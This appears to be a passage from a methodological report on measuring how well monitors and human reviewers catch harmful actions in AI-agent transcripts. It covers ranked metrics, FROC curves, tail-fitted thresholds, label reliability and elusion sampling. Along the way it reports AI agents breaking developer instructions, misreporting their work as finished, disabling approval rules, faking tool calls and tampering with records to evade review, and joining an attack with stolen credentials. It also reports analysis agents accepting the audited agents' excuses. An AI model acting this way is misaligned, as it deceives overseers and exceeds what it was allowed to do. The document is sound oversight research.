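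The Jaccard index makes uncertainty easier to calculate because it is an ordinary proportion. Carpentier and colleagues either calculate an interval for it and convert the ends to the F1 scale, or work directly with the logarithm of the odds of F1. The second method gives audit A's F1 of 0.67 a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.77, so two audits with the same score could still differ substantially. This interval is too narrow if findings in one transcript tend to be right or wrong together. For the same problem in patient data, Carpentier and colleagues use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples of whole patients and measuring how much the score varies. An audit would sample whole transcripts instead.

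An evaluator still needs harmless transcripts when the measures leave out true negatives. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes an auditor that watches a group of cooperating agents and is meant to raise an alarm at the step where the decisive error occurs. Its step recall is the share of unsafe runs in which the alarm came at exactly the right step, and its step precision is the same share among only the unsafe runs that got an alarm. If 100 runs are unsafe, 80 get an alarm and 40 of the alarms are at the right step, step recall is 0.40, step precision is 0.50 and their F1 is 0.44. Alarms on safe runs don't affect these scores, so an auditor could raise one on every safe run and still score the same. Someone who has to respond to the alarms needs to know about these false alarms too.

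### Ranked findings and fixed budgets

The measures above treat every finding alike, but most monitors score their findings, and reviewers start with the highest scores. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked findings that are correct. A reviewer can calculate it after reading those k findings, without counting true negatives or misses. It suits a team that knows how many findings it will read, such as the top 50 each week. Its drawback is that its maximum depends on how many harmful actions the collection contains. If there are only ten, precision at 100 can't exceed 0.10, even for a perfect monitor.

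Precision at k also takes no notice of order within the top k. Average precision does. It takes the precision at each rank where a correct finding occurs, adds these up, and divides by the number of harmful actions in the collection:

AP = (1/H) × (sum of precision at k over every rank k that holds a correct finding)

where H is the number of harmful actions. Suppose a monitor ranks ten findings and those at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7 are correct. The precisions at those ranks are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, which add up to 3.32. If the collection contains five harmful actions, average precision is 0.66. If it contains 20, average precision is 0.17.

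H is unknown in an open-ended audit. *Relevance Feedback Based Query Expansion Model*, a paper on document search, defines average precision over the set of relevant documents, which a test collection supplies in advance. An evaluator who runs standard software on an audit's own findings will usually divide by the number of correct findings instead of H. Here that number is four and the result is 0.83, which is correct only if the audit missed nothing.

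An evaluator can compare two monitors on the same collection even if H is unknown. Average precision and recall both have H as their denominator, so the evaluator can calculate the ratio between the two monitors' scores without knowing either score. If one monitor leads reviewers to 30 harmful actions and another leads them to 24, the first has 1.25 times the recall of the second, whether the collection contains 50 harmful actions or 500. This assumes that reviewers judged both monitors' findings with equal care.

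Recall at a fixed review budget is the share of all harmful actions that reviewers confirm in the time available. It's probably the closest of these measures to what a manager wants to know, and it can rank two monitors in the opposite order from precision at k. Suppose reviewers have 20 hours and the collection holds 50 harmful actions. Monitor X flags single steps, which take six minutes each to check, and monitor Y flags passages, which take half an hour each. Reviewers can check 200 of X's flags, confirming 30 harmful actions, or 40 of Y's, confirming 24. If only 16 of X's top 40 flags were correct, Y has the higher precision at 40 (0.60 against 0.40), but X has the higher recall within the budget (0.60 against 0.48). The order could change again with 100 hours, so an evaluator should report recall at several budgets if the real one isn't settled.

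### The free-response ROC curve

Radiologists needed a curve that shows the trade-off between finding lesions and making false marks without requiring a count of healthy places. Chakraborty's *The FROC paradigm* traces the term "free-response" to a 1961 experiment by Egan and colleagues, in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone in a stretch of noise, without knowing how many tones there would be or when. In the late 1970s, Bunch and colleagues applied the idea to radiology. They drilled small holes in Teflon sheets, X-rayed the sheets, and asked observers to mark every hole they could see and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. A mark counted as correct if it was within about a millimetre of a hole.

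The free-response ROC curve, or FROC curve, has the share of lesions found on the vertical axis and the number of false marks per image on the horizontal axis. Each confidence threshold gives one point. For an audit, the two coordinates at a threshold t become:

- recall = correct findings that score at least t / all harmful actions
- false findings per transcript = false findings that score at least t / all transcripts

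Recall can't exceed 1, but values on the horizontal axis have no upper limit. Their denominator is the number of transcripts, which is known exactly. The table applies this to audit A at three thresholds, assuming 25 transcripts and twelve minutes to check each finding.

| Threshold | Correct | False | Recall | False findings per transcript | False findings per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
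| Strict | 15 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Middle | 24 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Loose | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.25 |

The number of false findings per transcript lets a company predict its workload. At the loose threshold, 10,000 similar transcripts would produce about 4,000 false findings, or 800 hours of wasted reading. The number per reviewer hour behaves more like precision, because lowering the threshold increases both false findings and hours. It also accounts for findings that are slow to dismiss, which neither precision nor the rate per transcript does.

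Chance performance on a FROC curve still depends on the unit. An auditor who flagged all 240 steps of the billing session would reach a recall of 1 with 238 false findings, and one who flagged steps at random would on average fall on the straight line from zero to that point. If spans were counted instead, the line would end much further to the right. This makes little difference in the part of the curve that people use. At 0.4 false findings per transcript, random flagging of steps gives a recall of about 0.002, and random flagging of spans gives even less.

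The curve stops at the lowest threshold the audit used. *Empirical plots* explains why nobody should extrapolate beyond that point: we can't observe the false marks that a radiologist considered but didn't make, so we don't know how many more would have come with the next lesion. With a monitor, the evaluator can measure more of the curve by lowering the threshold and running it again, but human reviewers working from their own judgement have no such setting to change.

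People often want one number instead of a curve. *The potential of federated learning for self-configuring medical object detection* describes the common practice of averaging recall at several chosen rates of false findings. For the three thresholds above, that average would be 0.46. The choice of rates matters a lot, because including 8 false findings per transcript raises the scores of monitors that produce too many false findings to be practical. Recall also counts one transcript with 50 harmful actions as much as 50 transcripts with one each. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* avoids this by giving the lesions in each patient weights that add up to one. The score also depends on how close a finding must be to the harmful action to count as correct, which is the matching problem again.

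Chakraborty, who has worked on these curves since the 1980s, now considers the FROC plot a poor visual description of performance. One reason for caution is that the area under the curve has no fixed maximum, because the horizontal axis has no upper limit. Radiologists often prefer the alternative FROC curve, which keeps the vertical axis but replaces the horizontal one with the share of healthy cases that received at least one false mark. That share lies between 0 and 1, so the area does too.

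### When a false alarm rate per transcript still works

The horizontal axis of the alternative curve is a false alarm rate with the number of whole cases as its denominator. For an audit, the equivalent is the share of harmless transcripts with at least one false finding. Each transcript gets the score of its highest-scoring finding, and transcripts without findings rank below all the others. The evaluator can count the harmless transcripts if someone has established which ones are harmless.

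Steps can work in the same way if the evaluator fixes them in advance and judges every one. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a system to intervene in an agent's run at the right moment. Its labelling instructions require exactly one entry per agent action and treat user messages and tool results as context, so the harmless actions in those transcripts can be counted. False alarm rates per step are still hard to compare between agents, because the amount of work in a step varies.

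The false alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts with at least one false finding, so a transcript with one false finding counts the same as a transcript with forty. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* therefore reports two figures for healthy subjects, the share with any false mark and the average number of false marks. Suppose audit A's ten false findings all fall in its 15 harmless transcripts. The false alarm rate is 67% if they are in ten different transcripts and 7% if they are all in one, but the average is 0.67 per harmless transcript in both cases. Ten false findings in one transcript may have a single cause that an engineer can fix, such as a monitor that parses one log format incorrectly.

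The rate also rises with transcript length. If false findings occur independently at an average of one per 1,000 steps, a harmless transcript of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of having at least one, and a transcript of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Rates from two collections are therefore comparable only if the transcripts have similar lengths.

Accurate labels matter more as the false alarm rate gets lower. Suppose an evaluator assumes that 10,000 transcripts are harmless, but 30 of them contain harmful actions that nobody noticed. A monitor that flags 25 of those 30 and ten truly harmless ones appears to have a false alarm rate of 0.35%, but the true rate is 0.10%. Catching more of the hidden cases makes the monitor appear worse, so someone should read the highest-scoring "false alarms" before anyone uses them to set a threshold.

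### Estimating recall at very low false alarm rates

A company with ten million transcripts might tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.01%, which would mean reading about a thousand harmless transcripts. To measure recall at that rate, it needs to find the score threshold that only one in 10,000 harmless transcripts exceeds. If it has scored only 2,000 harmless transcripts, that threshold is probably higher than all of their scores.

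One option is to assume a shape for the whole distribution of scores. *Ethics2vec* (2025) describes the usual choice, the binormal model, in which harmless and harmful scores each follow a normal distribution. The false alarm rate at threshold t is 1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ₀) and recall is 1 − Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the harmful scores. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means are 3 apart, recall is 0.75 at a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.24 at 0.01%. But the fitted curve depends largely on the many ordinary scores in the middle, which may be a poor guide to the extremes. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) judged that this kind of fit probably gave biased results on a medical dataset where one group's scores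 were skewed.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records, uses only the top of the distribution. The peaks-over-threshold method works as follows:

1. Choose a high cutoff u, and record the share r of harmless scores that exceed it.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ (xi), which says how slowly the tail dies away.
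3. Estimate the false alarm rate at any higher threshold t as r × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). When ξ is zero, this becomes r × e^(−(t − u)/σ).
4. Solve for the t that gives the desired rate, and calculate the share of known harmful transcripts that score above it.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 harmless transcripts score above a cutoff of 6, so r is 0.05, and σ is 0.8. Harmful scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, in a normal distribution. The results for three values of the shape are:

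| Shape ξ | Threshold for a 1% rate | Recall | Threshold for a 0.01% rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.1 | 0.83 | 8.8 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 7.3 | 0.82 | 11.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 0.80 | 15.9 | 0.03 |

With only 100 scores in the tail, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.1, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with all three rows. This hardly matters at 1%, because 20 of the 2,000 scores lie above the threshold, which is enough to estimate it well. At 0.01%, recall could be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

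Most published methods have not been shown to work at the low false-alarm rates that large audits need. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses tail fitting to set alarm thresholds for data streams. It notes that tail fitting could in principle reach rates below one in N, where N is the number of harmless scores, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) reports that recall collapsed at very low target rates, both in simulations and on photographs of pills and circuit boards. Fingerprint examiners face a similar problem. The FRStat software estimates how often prints from different people would look as alike as a given pair, and *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) argues that its reliability depends on whether the fitted right tail of the non-matching scores resembles the real one.

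Recall at very low false alarm rates also depends on the upper tail of the harmful scores. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026), which deals with treated and untreated groups in experiments, describes the far left of the curve with a number γ (gamma) that compares the upper tails of the two groups' scores. In that region, recall is roughly proportional to the false alarm rate raised to the power γ. Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies recall by about 0.4 if γ is 0.2, and by about 0.1 if γ is 0.5. Estimating γ requires many extreme scores in both groups, which an evaluator with 50 known harmful transcripts won't have.

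Some monitors' scores have no tail to fit. Dubois and colleagues note that language models' scores often cluster at particular values, such as the ends of the scale. If a monitor scores from 0 to 10 and gives 60 harmless transcripts a 10, no threshold can separate those 60 from the worst real cases, which cannot score any higher. Even a continuous score may have a maximum, and the fitted tail must not extend past it. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which applies the method to document search, rules out positive values of ξ because its similarity scores cannot exceed 1. It also reports how often a tail had too few scores to fit, and how often the fitted maximum fell below the score of an item the search was supposed to find. Both checks would be easy to add to an audit.

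Running the monitor on fresh harmless transcripts tests a fitted threshold directly. If the monitor flags none of about 30,000, the true false positive rate is at most 0.01%, with 95% confidence. But a company with that many reliably labelled harmless transcripts could also have estimated the threshold directly from them, with much less need for a fitted tail.

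## Who decides which actions were harmful, and how reliable are the labels?

Every measure so far depends on the reference labels being correct. Those labels can be wrong if the company writes a flawed rule or the people applying it make mistakes.

### From a written rule to a label

A careful labelling procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the rule, including decisions on boundary cases.
2. Run a pilot in which several people label the same few transcripts, and rewrite the parts they read differently.
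3. Have at least two people label each transcript independently, without seeing each other's labels or the monitor's output.
4. Measure how well they agree before anyone changes a label.
5. Settle the disagreements by discussion, or let a third person decide. This is called adjudication.
6. Revise the rule where the disagreements show that it is unclear, and relabel the cases this affects.

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for measuring agents on problems with checkable answers, defines 17 kinds of error. To settle boundary cases, it states what evidence a labeller needs for each kind and what doesn't count. For example, a labeller can say that an agent ran out of budget only if the record shows that a limit stopped the run. A long transcript or a timeout in a single tool call isn't enough. An error counts even if the agent corrects it later.

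The billing company would need to make similar decisions, such as whether a login attempt counts as harmful if the database refuses it, or whether a deletion does if the agent restores the folder two steps later. Two labellers who decide these cases differently will keep disagreeing, however carefully they read.

For the sixth step, it helps to know what caused each disagreement. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, worked this out for political texts that a language model had labelled using a codebook (a written set of labelling rules). They review five to ten examples of each common disagreement between the model and the reference labels, and sort them into four groups:

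- The codebook clearly supports the reference label, so the model made an error.
- The codebook clearly supports the model's answer, or similar texts have different reference labels, so the reference labels are at fault.
- The codebook is incomplete or contradicts itself, and clearer wording would settle the matter.
- Settling the matter would need a new decision about what the category covers.

Tai and Li reword a codebook only when the same fault in its wording recurs in most of the examples. They then test the new wording on texts they didn't use to diagnose the fault. The revisions reduced the targeted errors in both codebooks they tried. Rewording can't help when a case needs a new decision. For example, only the company can decide whether switching off approvals in a practice repository breaks its rule, so a labeller shouldn't have to guess.

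Written rules often leave out things that trained labellers know. One of the two codebooks covers politicians' statements about European summits. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa) of 0.78 after several rounds of training. According to Tai and Li, independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many doubtful cases in conversation. A monitor given only the written rule is in the same position as the outside coders, so some of its apparent errors may be departures from unwritten conventions.

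### What labelling costs

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the labelling work in unusual detail. The paper introduces an automatic evaluator that looks for hallucinations in the transcripts of agents that search the web and write reports. To check it, two annotators with master's degrees in computer science independently labelled the same 20 transcripts. Each transcript had about 155 actions and 286 claims, or about 8,800 units in total. At 10 to 20 seconds per unit, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours.

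The annotators' kappa was 0.83. They resolved disagreements by discussion, and the team used the results to improve the evaluator's prompts. They did this three times. If both annotators relabelled everything each time, the labelling took 150 to 300 hours, or 7.5 to 15 hours per transcript, not counting the discussions.

The share of units with discrepancies fell from 71% in the first round to 46% in the second and 4% in the third. The team seems to have used the same 20 transcripts throughout, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the prompts to those transcripts. The final result is also hard to reconcile with the top rating the evaluator received on the team's own scale, which allows at most five minor discrepancies per transcript, because 4% of 441 units is about 18.

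An evaluator can compare a claim with a source in ten to twenty seconds, but judging whether an agent had permission to change a setting can require reading much of the transcript. Reading a million-token transcript once at 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours. Evaluators can therefore label only a few long transcripts in full, and which ones they choose affects what they can conclude about the rest.

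### What agreement does and doesn't show

Zhou and colleagues got a much lower kappa than Zhan and colleagues. Two people independently labelled failed runs, 42 of which remained after the researchers removed cases such as correct answers wrongly recorded as failures. Each transcript required 17 yes-or-no decisions, for a total of 714. The two people agreed on 86.8% of these, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.472.

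The gap arises because most of the answers were "no". The published figures imply that both people marked an error in about 57 decisions, only one did in about 94, and neither did in about 563. When at least one of them marked an error, they usually disagreed. Given how often each said "yes", they would have agreed on about 75% of decisions by chance, so kappa is (0.868 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or about 0.47.

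Zhan and colleagues' annotators judged small units one at a time, while Zhou and colleagues' had to decide whether each kind of error occurred anywhere in a transcript. Because the tasks differed, the gap between 0.83 and 0.472 doesn't show that one team was more careful. An open-ended audit for harmful actions is more like Zhou and colleagues' task, so its labellers will probably find it hard to reach 0.83.

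Some researchers avoid kappa when one answer is much more common than the others. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, report the percentage of matching labels instead, because kappa can be low even when labellers agree at a high rate. This is true, but for rare harms a low kappa is often a useful warning. Suppose two people label 1,000 steps and agree on 900:

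| | Both say harmful | Only one says harmful | Neither says harmful | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is common | 450 | 100 | 450 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Harm is rare | 10 | 100 | 890 | 90% | 0.11 |

In the second row, the labellers agree on only 10 of the 110 steps that either marked. An evaluator who measured recall against one person's labels would get a very different result with the other's. It is safer to report F1 as well. For Zhou and colleagues' two labellers, F1 was 0.548.

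Their study shows how much the choice of labeller can affect measured recall. When the model GPT-5.6-sol labelled the same transcripts, its recall was 0.55 against one person's labels and 0.75 against the other's. On average, the model agreed with the two people slightly more often (88.0%) than they agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better labeller. It matched one person in 91.5% of decisions and the other in 84.5%, so it may just have interpreted the rules much like the person it matched more often.

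Agreement also can't reveal harm that everyone overlooked. If both labellers miss a harmful action at step 212, their labels count as a match. Discussion doesn't solve this problem. Zhan and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 1.0 after talking through their differences, but that only means no differences remained. Evaluators should keep the original labels so that readers can see how much the discussion changed.

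### A model labels 20,574 coding sessions

People cannot label tens of thousands of transcripts at these speeds. Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 do most of the work on 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software repositories. They were looking for episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns that become visible when a developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. Their pipeline has three stages:

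1. Extraction: the model reads a whole session and writes a record of each episode, with quotations and their places in the transcript. To fit long sessions in, the researchers cut the middle out of long agent turns, keeping 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. This stage produced 29,896 records.
2. Validation: the same model checks whether the quotations support each record. The researchers added this stage after reading 100 records and finding two recurring mistakes. The model had criticised behaviour that the developer never objected to, and it had reported that the agent failed to do things that the agent might have done outside the log. Validation kept 16,118 records, or 54%.
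3. Labelling: the model labels the form, cause and severity of each remaining episode and whether anyone resolved it. Two researchers had developed the categories for form and cause over three rounds, starting with 100 records that they coded independently.

The most common form was breaking an explicit instruction from the developer, which occurred in 38% of episodes. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. The model classified only 11 episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent's changes to a cloud configuration destroyed user data.

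People checked small samples of the results:

| Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the validated records real episodes? | 200 records | Precision 0.93 |
| Do two researchers choose the same labels? | 100 records | 78% agreement |
| Does the model match the researchers' agreed labels? | The same 100 records | 82% accuracy |
| Did the pipeline capture the episodes in a session? | 30 sessions | Mean rating 1.77 out of 2 |

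The last row reports the only direct human check for missed episodes, but recall can't be calculated from it. Annotators scored a session 0 if the pipeline had missed valid episodes, 1 if its list was partially complete, and 2 if it had captured everything. A session where the pipeline found nine of ten episodes could get the same score as one where it found one of two. A mean of 1.77 could come from 23 complete sessions and 7 partial ones, or from 26 complete, 1 partial and 3 scored 0.

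Three other tests provide some indirect evidence about missed episodes. The researchers loosened the validation prompt and read 30 of the additional records it kept. Three were real episodes, so the stricter prompt discards some correct records. They also repeated the extraction on 30 sessions without cutting any text. The two sets of episodes had a Jaccard index of 0.82, so nearly one in five distinct episodes appeared in only one set. In the third test, they ran the whole pipeline on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8. It found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, but the two models may have found different episodes.

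The severity labels are less reliable than the average accuracy suggests. The study's headline result is that the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes. But the model matched the researchers' agreed severity label in only 64 of the 100 checked records. If it labelled about 90 of those 100 "effort or trust only", as it did in the full collection, the researchers labelled at least 26 of those 90 differently. The published accuracy doesn't show whether they thought the damage in those records was worse or milder. An audit that reports only serious harm would depend heavily on the severity labels.

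The definition also leaves out anything the developer missed or fixed without comment. In the billing session, nobody objected to the database login or the disabled approval rule, so neither would have counted. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### How imperfect labels distort the scores

Suppose a collection contains 100 harmful actions and a reviewer finds 70 of them. An evaluator uses those 70 as reference labels to test a monitor. The monitor finds 60 harmful actions, 55 of which are among the reviewer's 70.

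| | Reviewer found | Reviewer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Monitor missed | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In this example, the reviewer's labels overstate the monitor's recall and understate its precision. The monitor found 55 of the 70 actions labeled harmful, so its measured recall is 0.79, but it found only 60 of the 100 actions that were actually harmful, so its true recall is 0.60. Five of its correct findings count as false because the reviewer missed those actions. If the monitor also made 20 findings that really were false, its measured precision is 55/80, or 0.69, while its true precision is 60/80, or 0.75.

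Measured recall is too high because the monitor and the reviewer tend to miss the same harmful actions. The monitor found 79% of the harmful actions that the reviewer found, but only 17% of those the reviewer missed. This overlap is likely to be common in practice, since both can easily spot a blatant deletion but have trouble spotting harm spread over eighty steps.

If the monitor had been equally likely to find the harmful actions the reviewer caught and those the reviewer missed, it would have found 42 of the 70 caught and 18 of the 30 missed. Measured recall would then be 42/70, or 0.60, which matches true recall, but measured precision would fall to 42/80, or 0.53. An evaluator comparing the two monitors would prefer the one that tends to miss the same actions as the reviewer, even though both have a true recall of 0.60. The other monitor would be much more useful alongside the reviewer,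 because together they would find 88 harmful actions instead of 75.

Rereading the apparent false findings corrects precision but can make measured recall less accurate. Suppose the evaluator rereads the first monitor's 25 apparent false findings and adds the five correct ones to the reference labels. Precision becomes 60/80, or 0.75, which is the correct value. Recall becomes 60/75, or 0.80, which is further from the true value than before, because the evaluator has added harmful actions that the monitor found but none of the 25 that both the monitor and the original labels missed.

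Harmless steps wrongly labeled as harmful have the opposite effect and lower measured recall. If there are also 9,900 harmless steps and the reviewer mislabels 1% of them, the reference labels will include 99 false positives. A monitor that flags none of these will have a measured recall of 55/169, or 0.33. When harm is rare, a small error rate on harmless steps can therefore distort the estimate more than the 30 harmful actions the reviewer missed.

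### When a model helps the labeller

Labelling is faster if a model suggests findings and people confirm or reject them, but people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. A labeller may accept a doubtful suggestion because it comes with a plausible explanation, and may search less carefully where the model found nothing.

Suppose the reviewer in the example sees the monitor's 80 findings before starting. The reviewer accepts all 60 correct ones and half of the 20 false ones. Working alone, the reviewer had found 15 harmful actions that the monitor missed, but now searches less and finds only 8. The reference labels therefore contain 78 entries, 70 of which came from the monitor. The monitor's measured recall is 70/78, or 0.90, and its precision is 70/80, or 0.88. Both scores rise considerably, although the monitor is the same.

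This effect may have slightly influenced Tang and colleagues' precision check. The annotators judged finished records, each with a written description and supporting quotations, and disagreed on only 6 of 200. They may have agreed so often mostly because judging one explicit claim is easier than searching a transcript for errors, but a well-presented case is also easier to accept.

An evaluator can measure anchoring by hiding the model's suggestions for a random half of the transcripts. If labellers find fewer additional harmful actions when they can see the suggestions, the assisted labels will overstate the monitor's recall. Where time allows, labellers should record their own answers before seeing the model's.

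The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had no time for such precautions. During a cybersecurity test, about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of the models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

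The analysis agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. They rated each example from 1 to 5 and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but they didn't have time to read much of the results from several of the searches.

The researchers did catch some errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the audited agents' technique for faking tool calls, in which the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. After the researchers came across some examples, they added a search for tampering, and the follow-up analysis found at least 96 successful cases. Nobody knows how many other behaviours went unnoticed because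 no search targeted them.

The analysis agents also tended to accept the excuses of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the change. According to The Indian Express, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the main trouble with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous".

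This adds another layer of anchoring, because the model can adopt the agent's account of events and the human reviewer can then adopt the model's. Asking the same model again gives little protection against this. METR still concluded that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, which seems right given the volume of text. The examples that researchers verified are good evidence that those events happened, but counts that rest on the model's labels, including the figure of 700 attackers, are less certain.

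### Estimating errors when no labeller is always right

Latent-class methods estimate how often each labeller errs without treating any labeller as correct. They assume that each transcript has a true but unobserved (latent) class, harmful or harmless, and infer the error rates from the pattern of agreement among several labellers, which can be people, monitors or both.

Let π (pi) be the prevalence, and let each labeller i have a recall rᵢ and a false alarm rate fᵢ. With three labellers, the chance that the first two mark a transcript as harmful and the third doesn't is

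π·r₁·r₂·(1 − r₃) + (1 − π)·f₁·f₂·(1 − f₃)

The first term covers harmful transcripts and the second covers harmless ones. Each of the eight possible patterns of answers has a similar formula, and the method looks for the values that best explain how often each pattern occurred.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a procedure for this and applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. It works as follows:

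1. Take the majority's answer as a provisional label for each case.
2. Use the provisional labels to estimate the prevalence and each labeller's error rates.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each case is harmful.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, with the probabilities as the new labels, until the numbers stop changing.

Giving more weight to accurate labellers is more informative than taking a majority vote. Suppose 2% of transcripts are harmful, and each of three labellers has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If exactly two of them mark a transcript as harmful, there is a 96% chance that it is. If only one does, the chance is 6%.

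Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate recall and false alarm rates with only two labellers, using tuberculosis tests as their example. When two labellers work on one collection, there are five unknowns (two recalls, two false alarm rates and the prevalence), but the four possible answer patterns provide only three independent frequencies. If the same two labellers also work on a second collection with a different prevalence, there are six unknowns and six independent frequencies, which is just enough to solve for them. An evaluator might use transcripts from a careful agent and a careless one as the two collections.

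Their method assumes that each labeller has the same error rates in both collections. This could easily be wrong for agents, since a careless agent's harmful actions may be more blatant and easier to find. Harmful actions must also be substantially more common in one collection than in the other, or the second collection adds almost no information. Both methods also assume that labellers do better than chance, because the numbers fit equally well if "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped.

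Both methods in their basic form also assume that, among transcripts of the same true class, labellers make mistakes independently. Three runs of the same monitor badly violate this assumption. They will give nearly identical answers, and either method will rate all three as excellent labellers because they agree.

Human reviewers can break the assumption just by finding the same cases difficult. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. In 50, the harm is obvious and each of three reviewers has a 90% chance of finding it. In the other 50, it is well hidden and each has a 10% chance. No reviewer ever marks a harmless transcript. On average, all three reviewers will mark about 36.5 transcripts, exactly two will mark 13.5, and exactly one will mark 13.5. Fitting the latent-class formula to these averages gives:

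| | Truth | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 100 | 52 |
| Recall of each reviewer | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| False alarm rate of each reviewer | 0% | 0.4% |

The estimate fits the frequencies perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal the mistake. The formula has only two classes, and it puts most of the hidden harms in the harmless one. When only one reviewer spots a hidden harm, the method usually treats it as a false alarm.

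An expert can expose this error by closely rereading the roughly 14 transcripts that only one of the three reviewers marked. Under the fitted model, only about 2 of them are harmful, but the expert would find that all of them are, which would show that the estimated recall of 0.89 is wrong. Rereading these transcripts still wouldn't find the 36 or 37 harmful ones that no reviewer marked.

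## How can missed actions be estimated by sampling what was not flagged?

To estimate how many harmful transcripts an audit missed, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. The sample has to be random so that the result can be scaled up to the rest.

Recall calculated only from checked transcripts is usually too high. In the audit of 10,000 transcripts, reviewers checked only the 200 that the monitor had flagged and confirmed 120 of them as harmful. Because all 120 had been flagged, recall among the checked transcripts is 120/120, or 1.00. Any other monitor with at least one confirmed flag would also score 1.00 if reviewers checked only the transcripts it flagged.

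Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually biopsy only the patients whose scans look suspicious, so calculating a scan's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from biopsied patients leaves out most of the tumours that the scan missed. Begg and Greenes (1983) published a correction that works if at least some patients with clear scans also had biopsies. It estimates the share of patients who are ill separately for each scan result, then multiplies each share by the total number of patients with that result, including those who had no biopsy.

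The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, whether a patient was tested did not depend on whether they were ill, apart from differences the researchers recorded and adjusted for. Audits can easily break this assumption. Suppose engineers read 300 unflagged transcripts because users complained about them, and found 6 harmful. Scaling that 2% up to all 9,800 unflagged transcripts gives 196 misses, which is probably far too many because the complaints led the engineers to the worst transcripts.

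### The elusion test

Lawyers who search company files have to show a court that they haven't left too much behind. They draw a random sample from the documents that their search rejected and count how many are relevant after all. The share of rejected documents that are relevant is the elusion rate, and the check is an elusion test. For an audit, the elusion rate is the share of unflagged transcripts that are in fact harmful. The test works like this:

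1. Fix the monitor, its threshold and the list of flagged transcripts.
2. Draw a random sample from all the unflagged transcripts.
3. Have reviewers read the sample as carefully as they read the flagged transcripts.
4. Multiply the share found to be harmful by the number of unflagged transcripts. This estimates the misses.

A team that changes the monitor after seeing the misses needs a fresh sample, because the new version may only be better at catching those particular misses.

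The third step is hard because a reviewer who knows that a transcript was unflagged will expect to find nothing in it. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries, guarded against this in a human audit of its reference answers. Experts received flagged and unflagged items shuffled together, with no indication of which were flagged. They also had to run each query instead of just reading it.

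Suppose reviewers read a random 500 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and find 2 harmful. The elusion rate is 2/500, or 0.4%, which gives about 39 misses among the 9,800. Recall is then 120/(120 + 39), or about 0.75.

That estimate rests on two transcripts, so it is very uncertain. An exact 95% interval for the elusion rate contains every rate at which the chance of finding two or fewer such transcripts in 500, and the chance of finding two or more, are both at least 2.5%. It runs from 0.05% to 1.44%, or 5 to 141 misses. Even after the team has read 500 transcripts, recall could still be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.96.

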